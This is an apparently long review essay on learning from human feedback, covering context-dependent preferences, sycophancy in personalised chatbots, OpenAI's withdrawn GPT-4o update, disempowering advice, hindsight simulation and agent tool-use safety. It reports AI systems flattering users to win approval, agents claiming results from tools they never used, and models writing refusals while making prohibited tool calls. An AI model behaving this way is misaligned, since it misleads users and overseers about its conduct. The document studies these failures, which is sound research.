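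Recording who made each choice would solve the problem for the ten people. But a reward model fitted to Ana's choices alone would still learn that she prefers short answers 60% of the time, and the trained system would give her short answers on Sundays too. The system would need information about her situation, though perhaps not her name, since most people with a train to catch want a short answer. Without such information, a reward model has no rule for when a short answer is better, which may be partly why the reward models that Verhoeven and colleagues studied so often memorised choices of short answers as exceptions.

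There is less evidence about how one person's judgements change than about how people differ. PRISM participants said in a survey what they wanted from AI models in general, and later rated their reasons for preferring particular answers. The two matched only weakly, although Kirk and colleagues warn that the task's design may have contributed. Judgements may change little with time alone. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the same images again after six months, and most of the ratings that changed moved by a single level. This was one person doing the same task in much the same situation, so the result can't show how much a change of situation matters.

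### Giving the reward model the context

Pitis and colleagues propose judging answers in two steps, first working out the context and then scoring the answers for that context. Write Δ for the true difference in value between two answers and Δ̂ for the model's estimate. If c is the real context and ĉ the one the model assumes, then

$$\text{error} \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

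The first term measures the error in the model's estimate when it is given the right context, and the second measures how much a wrong guess about the context changes that estimate. Suppose that on Sundays Ana values the short answer 2 less than the full one. If the model were told it was Sunday, it would estimate 1 less, but it guesses that she is in a hurry and estimates 1.5 more. The total error is 3.5, of which 1 would remain even with the right context and 2.5 comes from the wrong guess.

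To test the first term, GPT-4 Turbo was used to write more than 20,000 examples in which the better answer depends only on the context. In one, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better answer covers vitamins and history if the essay is for a nutrition class, and sales if it is for a business competition. The context may be a criterion (what a good answer should contain) or a scenario (why the person is asking). For a third test, GPT-4 Turbo chose between the answers on behalf of five invented users, and each model was given only a description of the user.

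| What the model knows | GPT-4 Turbo | Ordinary 7B reward model | The same model after training with contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 50.2% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| User profile | 73.8% | 70.7% | 80.3% |
| Scenario | 74.8% | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Criterion | 90.1% | 86.7% | 98.5% |

Training with contexts helps, although the test's scenarios and criteria came from the same process as the training data. On a separate benchmark, the model scored 67.9% before training and 78.7% after, compared with 64.0% for GPT-4 Turbo.

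Models sometimes failed to follow the stated context. When Pitis and colleagues asked for bad examples and said that poor answers should get higher ratings, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model still rated the normally better answer higher in 86.5% of pairs from one dataset. Their own model did so in 29.3% of those pairs, but in 51.8% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

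Working out the context seems to be the harder step. When GPT-4 guessed a likely context for each of 1,000 real votes from Arena, using the prompt and the two answers, the trained model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. When GPT-4 could also see which answer the user had picked, accuracy rose to 90.9%, but a context written with that knowledge may simply reveal the choice.

A user's earlier choices are a fairer source. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer each invented user's profile from some of their choices, then gave the profile to the reward model. Average accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with one inferred from two choices and 76.2% with one inferred from 32, close to the 80.3% with the true profile. But for one of the five users, 32 choices raised accuracy only from 53.0% to 60.5%. The users were also played by a language model, and real people are presumably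 less consistent.

Jia and colleagues started from real votes instead. They trained customisable reward models on Arena answers together with criteria, which were the reasons GPT-4o had suggested for preferring each answer. A 4-billion-parameter model picked the answer that fitted the criteria 97.27% of the time, compared with 91.96% for GPT-4.1.

This is easier than predicting the votes themselves, where ordinary reward models had done far worse. GPT-4o read both answers before writing the criteria, so each criterion already pointed to one of them. The 97% shows that a small model can apply a stated preference, even an unusual one, but not that it can discover what a given user wants.

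Users could state their criteria. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) asked people to choose between two mushrooms in a game and say which features they had based their choice on. If someone prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, its weight presumably didn't matter, so the method swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the new pair to the training data with the same winner. The method needed fewer comparisons to learn what people wanted, and answering the extra questions didn't significantly increase their effort.

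Mushrooms in the game have a few known features whose values add up, which isn't true of a eulogy. Ana could still easily say that she picked the short answer because she was in a hurry. In Community Alignment, people explained 44% of their choices in their own words, so developers can collect such reasons on a large scale. Asking for reasons helps most with context-dependent preferences, because people can usually describe their situation even when they can't explain what makes prose good.

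### Whether personalisation also learns a user's biases

A system that learns what Ana likes might also learn that she likes hearing she is right. The best recent evidence comes from chatbots with profiles in their prompts, not from personalised reward models. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages to draw a chatbot into agreeing with an invented user. They counted agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim needed correction or qualification.

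Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the models were responding to who the user was. When a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the message, the increase over having no profile shrank to 2.42 points.

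A personalised reward model could make sycophancy worse by rewarding whatever a user has voted for in the past. How much worse depends on the votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only a weak general preference for agreement in three datasets of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In many cases, the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

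When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the preference for agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The averages hide this difference, and it isn't clear what caused it, because the two datasets differ in their participants, prompts and instructions. A reward model personalised on votes like Arena's could learn to take a user's side in a quarrel when the user is in the wrong.

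This is a reason to limit what context can change, but not to withhold it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest leaving profiles out, or summarising them differently, when a task calls for correcting the user. A developer could also let Ana's situation affect the length, tone and level of detail of an answer while judging its accuracy by the same standard for everyone. That separation is fairly easy for a question about pensions but much harder when she asks who was right in an argument with her sister, because the facts that make the advice useful also show which answer she hopes to hear.

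## Preferences about the long run, when feedback is given at once

Feedback nearly always comes within minutes of reading a response. A user who asks about leaving her job wants advice that she will still endorse in a year, but even a rater who knows all about her savings and family has to judge the advice before she has followed it.

### Short-term help and long-term goals

How much this matters depends on what the system is supposed to learn. *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, describes two extremes. A narrow learner works out what a person is trying to do now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. An ambitious learner works out what the person wants in the very long run, well enough to keep pursuing it if the person died tomorrow. It might take steps the person would never have chosen, because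 it expects them to serve the person's real aims better.

Christiano, the first author of the backflip paper, thinks the ambitious version is very hard. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and often there may be no single thing they want. He doesn't see how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version looks manageable, but a capable machine could make much better long-term plans than people can, and a system that only helps with tasks like Tuesday's appointment would never use that ability.

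He still argues that narrow learning can achieve more than it seems to, for three reasons. Some of the goals people pursue now are about the future, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and finding out what they want. A system could learn these goals and pursue them as capably as it can, while people keep the resources and decide later what to do with them. A system could also help people deliberate with fewer mistakes, even if it cannot predict what they will conclude. And people with good assistants can make sophisticated plans of their own, so help with each short-term step may be enough.

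Much of this depends on the system keeping a person's options open when it doesn't know what she wants in the end. Readers of the essay have objected that this is also hard to learn. Suppose the user is about to leave her job. Her savings, a good reference and her professional licence all keep options open, but which are worth protecting depends on what she might want to do next. If a system has learned only how much she valued each of them in the past, it has no way to judge their value in a new situation. It might keep protecting a licence for a profession that no longer exists. A partial answer is that the system needs only a rough idea of people's final goals, for example that they would rather live than die, and doesn't have to pursue those goals directly, but nobody has shown how rough the idea can be.

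Deliberation has a similar weakness. People sometimes reach good conclusions because they couldn't act immediately on an earlier conviction, and an assistant that removes every obstacle would also remove the delay that protected them.

### What a short clip leaves out

Even narrow learning requires the system to interpret short-term judgements correctly. To learn from short clips like those in the backflip experiment, developers usually assume that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the larger total, which is called the partial return. If r_t is the reward at step t,

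$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^A - \sum_t r_t^B\Big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with each clip's total as its score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider where a clip leads. They propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. Let V(s) be the most that anyone could earn from situation s onwards. When actions have certain results,

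$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V(\text{end})\Big)$$

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(B) - \text{regret}(A)\big)$$

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Every move subtracts 1 from its reward, and arriving adds 50. On path A, the van drives two moves away from the destination and picks up a coin that adds 1. On path B, it drives two moves towards the destination.

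Path A has a partial return of −2 + 1 = −1 and path B has −2, so the first formula predicts that people prefer A 73% of the time. The best driving from the start would earn 50 − 5 = 45. Path A ends seven moves away, where the best driving earns 43, so its regret is 45 − (−1 + 43) = 3. Path B ends three moves away, where the best driving earns 47, so its regret is 45 − (−2 + 47) = 0. The second formula predicts that people prefer B 95% of the time.

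Knox and colleagues tested both formulas on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who had first learned the rules of a similar delivery game. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving each actual choice a probability of about 54% with partial return, about 57% with regret and 50% with guessing (as geometric means). The improvement is modest, and neither formula predicts individual choices well. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still varied with how much each clip had improved or worsened the van's position.

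The choice of formula also affected what a system learned. With many human choices, both formulas produced near-optimal driving. With few, the regret formula did so more often than the partial return formula. Knox and colleagues had collected extra choices to help the partial return formula. Without those choices, it produced worse driving than random moves.

One reason for such failures is that partial return can leave it unclear whether the agent should reach a goal or avoid it. If the reward for every move is −1, the van should reach its destination as quickly as possible, but if the reward is +1, it should never arrive. Changing the reward from −1 to +1 raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them are equally probable under both rewards. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot trained to maximise its total score over a conversation.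 If a typical answer scores above zero, the chatbot gains by keeping the user talking, and if it scores below zero, the chatbot gains by ending the conversation. Comparisons between single answers can't determine whether a typical answer should score above or below zero.

Choices between single answers also cannot show how much people care about what happens later. Systems that act over many steps often use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for 35% of its value, and with γ = 0 it counts for nothing. When each comparison covers a single answer, as it usually does for language models, the only reward is at t = 0, where the multiplier is 1 for any γ. Under the partial return formula, the choices therefore contain no information about γ.

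In theory, the regret model doesn't have these gaps, but it assumes that raters can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where raters lack expertise. Their participants could see the whole map and knew what every move cost. A rater who reads advice about leaving a job can't see what would follow, so V(end) is only the rater's guess about the user's future.

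### Changing what raters are asked

Another way to make the formula and the raters agree is to change the raters' task. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, first published in 2025. They tried to change how people turned their values into choices, not the values themselves.

First, one group saw each path's partial return and another saw its regret. Each group's choices fitted the corresponding formula better than the choices of a control group that saw neither number, and systems trained on the first two groups' choices usually drove better. But a developer who could display these numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need anyone's feedback.

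Training people to work out the numbers themselves is more practical. With ten people in each group, this also brought choices closer to whichever formula the researchers had taught. When people applied what they had learned in the delivery game to a different game with a spaceship, the training still worked for partial return but not for regret. People who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the calculation tired them.

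The easiest change was to reword the question. One group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?", and another was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about immediate outcomes shifted answers slightly but significantly towards partial return. The question about decision-making produced no significant shift, perhaps because people already judged that way. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to make people consider a path's expected result instead moved them significantly towards regret. Each group had only nine or ten people, so these experiments can show that wording matters but are too small to establish which wording to use.

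Teaching people to ignore the long run can work in the game, because the system learns what each move immediately gains or loses and then plans all the way to the destination. That planning accounts for the later consequences that the raters ignored. A chatbot trained on one answer at a time doesn't plan this way, so if its raters judge only immediate outcomes, nothing later in the process accounts for the long run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that, to their knowledge, preferences over conversations with several turns have not become common in training. For chatbots, the question about good decisions therefore seems the better one to ask, even though people may answer it badly.

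### What people approve of at the time

Outside games, people's immediate approval sometimes goes to conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week of December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, which takes three forms:

- Reality distortion: the conversation could lead the user to believe something false, as when the chatbot confirms that the user's family is conspiring against them.
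- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the verdict.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions that depend on personal values, for example by sending a breakup message exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The study measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a person really values or does next. Language models sorted the conversations, so no researcher had to read them. The most common severe form was potential for reality distortion, found in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would give 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any form was far more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

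The exact rates are uncertain. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, from none to severe. Confusing a few moderate cases with severe ones could considerably change a figure as small as 0.076%.

The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The pattern was the same across subjects, so more generous ratings for conversations about relationships don't fully explain it.

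These ratings don't show that users liked the harmful part. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. Users who give ratings may also be unusual. Sharma and colleagues mention another possibility, that many people really want to defer to an adviser. But if users found this kind of help unpleasant, their ratings would probably have shown it.

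In conversations with signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or adopted its moral judgements against their own values. Some of these users had sent messages the chatbot had drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". Approval was above average when users had come to believe something false.

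The low ratings are only weak evidence that feedback captures long-run harm. The researchers found these cases largely by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The ratings reflected harm only when users noticed it and came back to the same conversation. Someone who regrets a message a month later probably won't go back and change a thumbs up, and someone who still believes a false story has no reason to.

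Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would pass on this bias. They wrote 3,600 conversations in which a user invites the chatbot to take over, for example by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw a disempowering answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers then picked the best answer from increasingly large sets of them. The share of disempowering answers among its picks would rise with the size of the set if the reward model favoured disempowerment, and fall if it penalised it.

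The share hardly changed. The reward model was therefore better than raw thumbs ratings would suggest, but it often picked a disempowering answer when others were available. The language model that graded the answers also sometimes gave different grades to answers with the same advice because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

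### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Immediate approval had too much influence on the update's training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

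The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying this signal is often useful, because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

It is easy to see how this could happen without either signal changing. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. With equal weights, the honest answer leads by 0.5. If the thumbs signal has three times the weight of the main one, the flattering answer leads by 0.5. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

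*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's automated evaluations missed the problem before the release. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in trials had preferred it to the old version. Those trials measured immediate approval, as the feedback signal had, so they could hardly reveal what was wrong with that signal. In a statement that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

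This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake. The company made several changes at once, so the thumbs signal may not have been the only cause. But the account fits what Sharma and colleagues found in the ratings of another company's chatbot.

Neither case can show that agreeable advice leaves people worse off, because people who seek agreement may differ from those who don't. Experiments are better evidence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied advice about people's real conflicts with others. As Sharma and colleagues summarise the result, talking to a sycophantic AI model made people less willing to repair the relationship. If someone asks who was right in an argument with her sister, the answer that pleases her may also make a reconciliation less likely. A thumbs up she gives on the spot can't reflect that effect.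 Willingness to make up is only an intention, though, and sometimes it's better not to make up.

### Judging after the outcome

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is hard to measure by the obvious method of waiting and asking again, because after a year the company has probably replaced the model that gave the advice, many people won't answer, and many other things will have affected their lives.

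Randomised trials can separate the effect of a system from other influences. Sharma and colleagues cite two trials of the psychological effects of sustained AI use, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing. Such a trial can show whether a system helps people on average, but not which of two answers to reward, which developers need to know for training.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a method from 2025, avoids waiting for an answer's real consequences. A model simulates what might happen after the user follows the answer, and the rater sees this simulated outcome before judging, instead of having to guess where the advice leads.

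Suppose one answer encourages the user to leave her job at once, and another advises her to save for six months first. Leaving at once is worth 1 if it works out and −1 if it doesn't, and it works out 30% of the time, so its average value is −0.4. The cautious advice is worth 0.3. The encouraging answer is persuasive, and a rater who has just read it thinks the plan has an 80% chance of working. Leaving at once then seems worth 0.6, and the rater prefers the encouraging answer 57% of the time.

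Now suppose the rater learns the outcome before comparing the answers. When leaving works out, the rater compares 1 with 0.3 and prefers the encouraging answer 67% of the time. When it doesn't, the rater compares −1 with 0.3 and prefers the encouraging answer 21% of the time. The average is 0.3 × 67% + 0.7 × 21%, or about 35%, so the rater now prefers the cautious answer more often. Training widens the difference. If the system starts out equally likely to give either answer and β = 0.1, optimal training on judgements made before the outcome is known makes it encourage people to leave at once about 95% of the time. Training on judgements made afterwards reduces this to about 0.2%.

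When raters see simulated outcomes, which answer they prefer depends on how often the simulator predicts success. In this example, the cautious answer is the better advice, and it wins as long as the simulator predicts success less than about 63% of the time. If the simulator predicts success 50% of the time, which is much too often, raters prefer the encouraging answer 44% of the time, so the cautious one still wins. If it predicts success 80% of the time, they prefer the encouraging answer 58% of the time, and the simulation hasn't helped.

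A simulator can therefore be fairly inaccurate and still help, as long as the persuasive answer influences it less than it influences the rater. That is an advantage over immediate feedback, because a system can't raise its score just by sounding more hopeful. But the simulator may well be a language model that reads the same answer, and language models acting as judges often favour sycophantic answers more than people do. Developers can't assume, then, that a hopeful tone won't influence the simulator. They would have to check its predictions against what happens to real people, which brings back the delay, though only for a sample of cases. Those checks are likely to be least reliable for advice about unusual decisions, because few people have made such decisions.

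Judging by outcomes also rewards luck. Knox and colleagues give the example of a lottery ticket, which is a bad purchase even for the winner. Averaging over many outcomes helps, but comparisons mostly record how often one answer does better than another, so a plan that usually works but sometimes loses the user her house could still be preferred. If raters saw a range of simulated outcomes for each answer, they could judge the decision instead of one result, which is closer to what regret measures.

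Hindsight doesn't help people who never find out they were wrong. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, most users who had acted on a false belief went on believing it, sometimes even after losing money or ending a relationship. They might well approve of the chatbot's answers again if asked a year later. To change their judgement, a developer would have to show them what was true as well as what happened, and a simulator can do that only if it has the correct facts.

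The developer also has to choose how far ahead to simulate. Someone who leaves her job may regret it after three months, when her savings run low, but be glad of it after two years. A system trained on three-month simulations would learn to advise her to stay, while one trained on two-year simulations would learn to advise her to leave, even if both sets of simulations were perfectly accurate.

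## Situations the feedback never covered

Developers can simulate what happens after someone leaves her job because many people have left jobs before. Some situations have no such history. A chatbot may receive a request unlike any that raters judged, or a developer may connect it to a bank account when all its feedback came from conversations. The system then applies what it learned elsewhere, and this can fail for three reasons:

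- People have a preference, but none of their recorded choices revealed it.
- The system learned the preference through a concept, such as "a message from Dad", that no longer fits the situation.
- People have no preference yet, as with Ana and an AI that speaks in her dead father's voice.

New comparisons can reveal a preference that people already have, but not one that they have yet to form.

### Two preferences that always agree

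Suppose a reward model considers only two features of an answer: whether it does what the user asked for (a) and whether it is good for the user (g). Each is 1 or 0, and the score is

$$r = w_{\text{asked}}\,a + w_{\text{good}}\,g$$

In the training data, users ask for recipes, emails and working code. In every pair of answers, the better one has both features and the other has neither, so the gap between their scores is always w_asked + w_good. If raters pick the better answer 95% of the time, training brings this sum to about 3. The data don't determine how the sum divides between the two weights.

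Then a user asks how to put all her savings into one cryptocurrency. One answer gives her instructions (a = 1, g = 0), and the other advises against it and explains why (a = 0, g = 1). The gap in favour of the instructions is now w_asked − w_good, which could be almost anything:

| Weight on what she asked for | Weight on what is good for her | Picks the better answer in training | Prefers the instructions |
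|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 1 | 95% | 73% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |

Weights of 4 and −1 would fit the data just as well, but a model with those weights would give an answer a lower score for being good for the user. Even an unlimited number of similar comparisons couldn't distinguish between these models, and neither could a test on comparisons from the same source.

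Training still ends with particular weights, and the more conspicuous feature gets more weight, as with warmth and the father's voice. If both features are equally conspicuous, each weight ends at 1.5. If doing what the user asked is four times as conspicuous as being good for her, the model prefers following her instructions 93% of the time. These results don't depend on what raters would have said about the savings.

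### What comparisons can identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions different kinds of feedback can distinguish, given unlimited data. In the best case, people compare every possible stretch of behaviour, of any length, and choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Their choices then determine the reward for every step that can happen in the environment. The comparisons include a single step against an empty clip, which would settle whether each of the delivery van's moves should score +1 or −1.

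Other kinds of comparison determine the reward less precisely. When people compare only complete courses of action, moving reward from one step to another fits their choices equally well, as long as the total for every course changes by the same amount. People who never wavered would also reveal less than people who sometimes do, because their choices would show which option is better but not by how much.

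None of these comparisons covers steps that couldn't happen during training. Skalse and colleagues note that if a system later reaches very different situations, the learned reward isn't guaranteed to be right there and depends mostly on the learning algorithm's tendencies.

When a system learns by watching experts, even a change in how often familiar outcomes occur can leave it unable to tell whether an action is good or bad. Suppose an action leads to each of two outcomes half the time, and the experts' behaviour shows that the action is worth 0 on average. The first outcome could be worth +10 and the second −10, or the reverse. If the first outcome happens 90% of the time once the system is in use, the action is worth +8 in one case and −8 in the other. Learning from comparisons avoids this problem when raters are shown the outcomes.

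A trained reward model may do better than these results guarantee from the data alone, because it starts from a language model that already represents many similarities between situations.

### Reward models on unfamiliar inputs

The most direct measurement of this is old and small. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a DeBERTa-based reward model on English posts and summaries like those it had learned from, and then with the posts, the summaries or both machine-translated into French, Spanish and German.

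| What the researchers translated | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% |
| The post | 70.3% |
| The summaries | 65.7% |
| Both | 64.4% |

Translating both the prompts and the answers removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing, and unfamiliar answers lowered it more than unfamiliar prompts did. Some of the loss may come from the translations themselves, which could blur the difference between a good summary and a bad one.

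The researchers also inserted, deleted and replaced words in the summaries at random. The model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence when they changed only some of the words, but its confidence fell too when they changed most of them. A reward model's confidence may therefore be most misleading on inputs that are only slightly unfamiliar.

Later work mostly supports this. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the scores implied by DPO generalise worse than those of separate reward models to answers from another system, with accuracy falling by up to 7%. Models that check mathematics step by step also do worse on competition problems when trained on easier ones. But reward models trained on easy tasks can help a system improve on harder ones. Scores drop by about 20 points between RewardBench and RewardBench 2, but this is weaker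 evidence than it looks because the new prompts are also harder.

The newest tests concern agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as search engines and databases. A reward model for an agent has to judge a trajectory, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of paired trajectories in which the worse agent might, for example, report a result from a tool it never used. They tested score-only reward models, generative reward models and general-purpose language models as judges. All three had substantial difficulty, and their accuracy fell sharply on long trajectories.

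Two people independently judged 291 of the pairs and agreed well, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.86, so missing preferences don't explain this failure. But long trajectories are also harder to follow, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the drop. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that language models judging an agent's individual steps lean towards approval and struggle to tell harmless exploration from a mistake.

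Training on the new kind of task helps. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) made 30,000 comparisons of tool calls, using a program to score each call against a known correct one. Small reward models trained on these comparisons became up to 14.28% more accurate and outperformed much larger general-purpose models, including OpenAI's o3, on the researchers' own benchmark. It may also help to let the reward model retrieve evidence before judging long answers, as *OpenReward* (2025) describes. That model learned from only 27,000 examples and did better than RM-R1 on tests unlike its training data.

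### From refusing to acting

Moving a model from writing to acting severely tests what feedback has taught it. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) say in *Behavior Beyond Text* that developers still train and test safety mostly on text. The researchers wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, including 384 harmful requests, each in three matched versions. One was an ordinary chat message, another gave the model tools for actions such as wiring money or changing a student's grade, and the third added pressure to comply. A program checked every tool call against 20 rules, such as not skipping a required approval.

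Five open models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests in chat. For each model, the researchers then counted how many of the requests it had refused led to an unsafe tool call once it had tools:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
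| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

The last figure flatters Command R, which called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests. Every one of those calls was unsafe.

A safety reminder in the instructions reduced the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, compared with neutral instructions. These models had evidently learned something about the harms but didn't reliably apply it when they had tools.

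The comparison has weaknesses. Prompts in the tool versions named specific tools, so the wording changed too. Some of the gap could be chance, since a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it again. Gupta and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't show which part of training caused the gap. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar gap, including cases in which a model wrote a refusal while making a prohibited tool call.

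*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that more training can't solve this problem. Whether an agent should delete a folder depends on what the user authorised, which may not be in the text the model receives. This is another case of hidden context. The paper proposes giving the agent only the permissions it needs and enforcing them outside the model.

That argument is convincing when the text doesn't show whether an action is authorised, but many harmful actions are recognisable from the text. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on comparisons of whole trajectories, with an explicit safety check before each decision to act or refuse. This reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% on tests unlike the training data. Training can therefore prevent some harmful behaviour, but at least half of it remained, so permissions need to be restricted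 too.

### When a concept comes apart

Suppose that while Ana's father is alive, she always wants her phone's assistant to show his messages first. All his messages sound like him, use words he chose, and tell her how he is. The assistant may have learned to value any of these qualities, and so far it has made no difference which.

Suppose an assistant has learned from a woman's feedback to put one man's messages at the top of her inbox. After he dies, an app starts sending her messages that sound like him. If the assistant learned to favor messages that sound like him, it puts these at the top too. If it learned to favor words he chose himself, it gives them no weight. Both rules are natural extensions of her old preference, but they give opposite results.

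When a more detailed picture of the world adds distinctions that the old one didn't need, a goal defined in the old terms can be translated into the new ones in several natural ways that conflict. AI safety researchers call this model splintering. It has happened to people's own ideas, such as "honour", which once seemed a single clear concept although it covered good character, reputation, rank and chastity.

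Some failures on unfamiliar inputs are different. An image classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs may label a white cat a dog, but the word "cat" still clearly applies to that animal. In Ana's case, it has become unclear what counts as "a message from Dad".

One difficulty is deciding which ways of carrying a goal over to a new situation are natural. Someone can always invent a rule that fits every past message but makes an exception for the next one. If such rules counted, every new situation would splinter every goal. In practice, splintering is a matter of degree and depends on how simple a rule has to be to count.

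A developer can respond by expecting less of what the system has learned. By one definition, value learning is narrow if it produces the behaviour people want in some domain, without any expectation that it will work in new circumstances. (Christiano's definition instead concerned learning instrumental goals and values, the ones that serve some further end.) Each narrow learner gives sensible results on some range of inputs, and the wider that range, the more general the learner. A system that helps Ana with her goals in life has a much wider range than one that learns which food she likes. A system that behaved well on every possible input would amount to an ambitious learner.

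By this definition, the assistant learned well, because its rule worked for every message her father sent. It failed because it applied the rule outside its range. To avoid this, the system needs a way to handle the ambiguities it meets, but it doesn't need a complete theory of what makes a message "from" someone.

### Preferences that people have yet to form

If the assistant asked Ana about the app's messages, she might say at once that they aren't from her father. In that case, she had a preference that the assistant hadn't learned. But she might instead have no idea what she wants.

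Psychologists have long argued that people often construct a preference when asked for one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reviews the evidence. People may choose A over B but give B the higher rating when they score the two separately. They also decide differently when the same odds are described as a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. In a 1964 study of public opinion, people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their earlier answers, which suggests that many had no settled opinion.

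Feedback for AI systems shows similar effects. The same paper analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Three pairs are very few, and raters may have seen differences that the researchers didn't.

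These inconsistencies can affect what a reward model learns. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts on whether the prompt was harmful, because consistent raters gave higher harm scores. But their scores aren't necessarily more accurate, since somebody who rates nearly everything 100 will be very consistent.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether people notice when someone else changes their answer. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice. In four of each person's trials, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed the switch in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised the response they had rejected.

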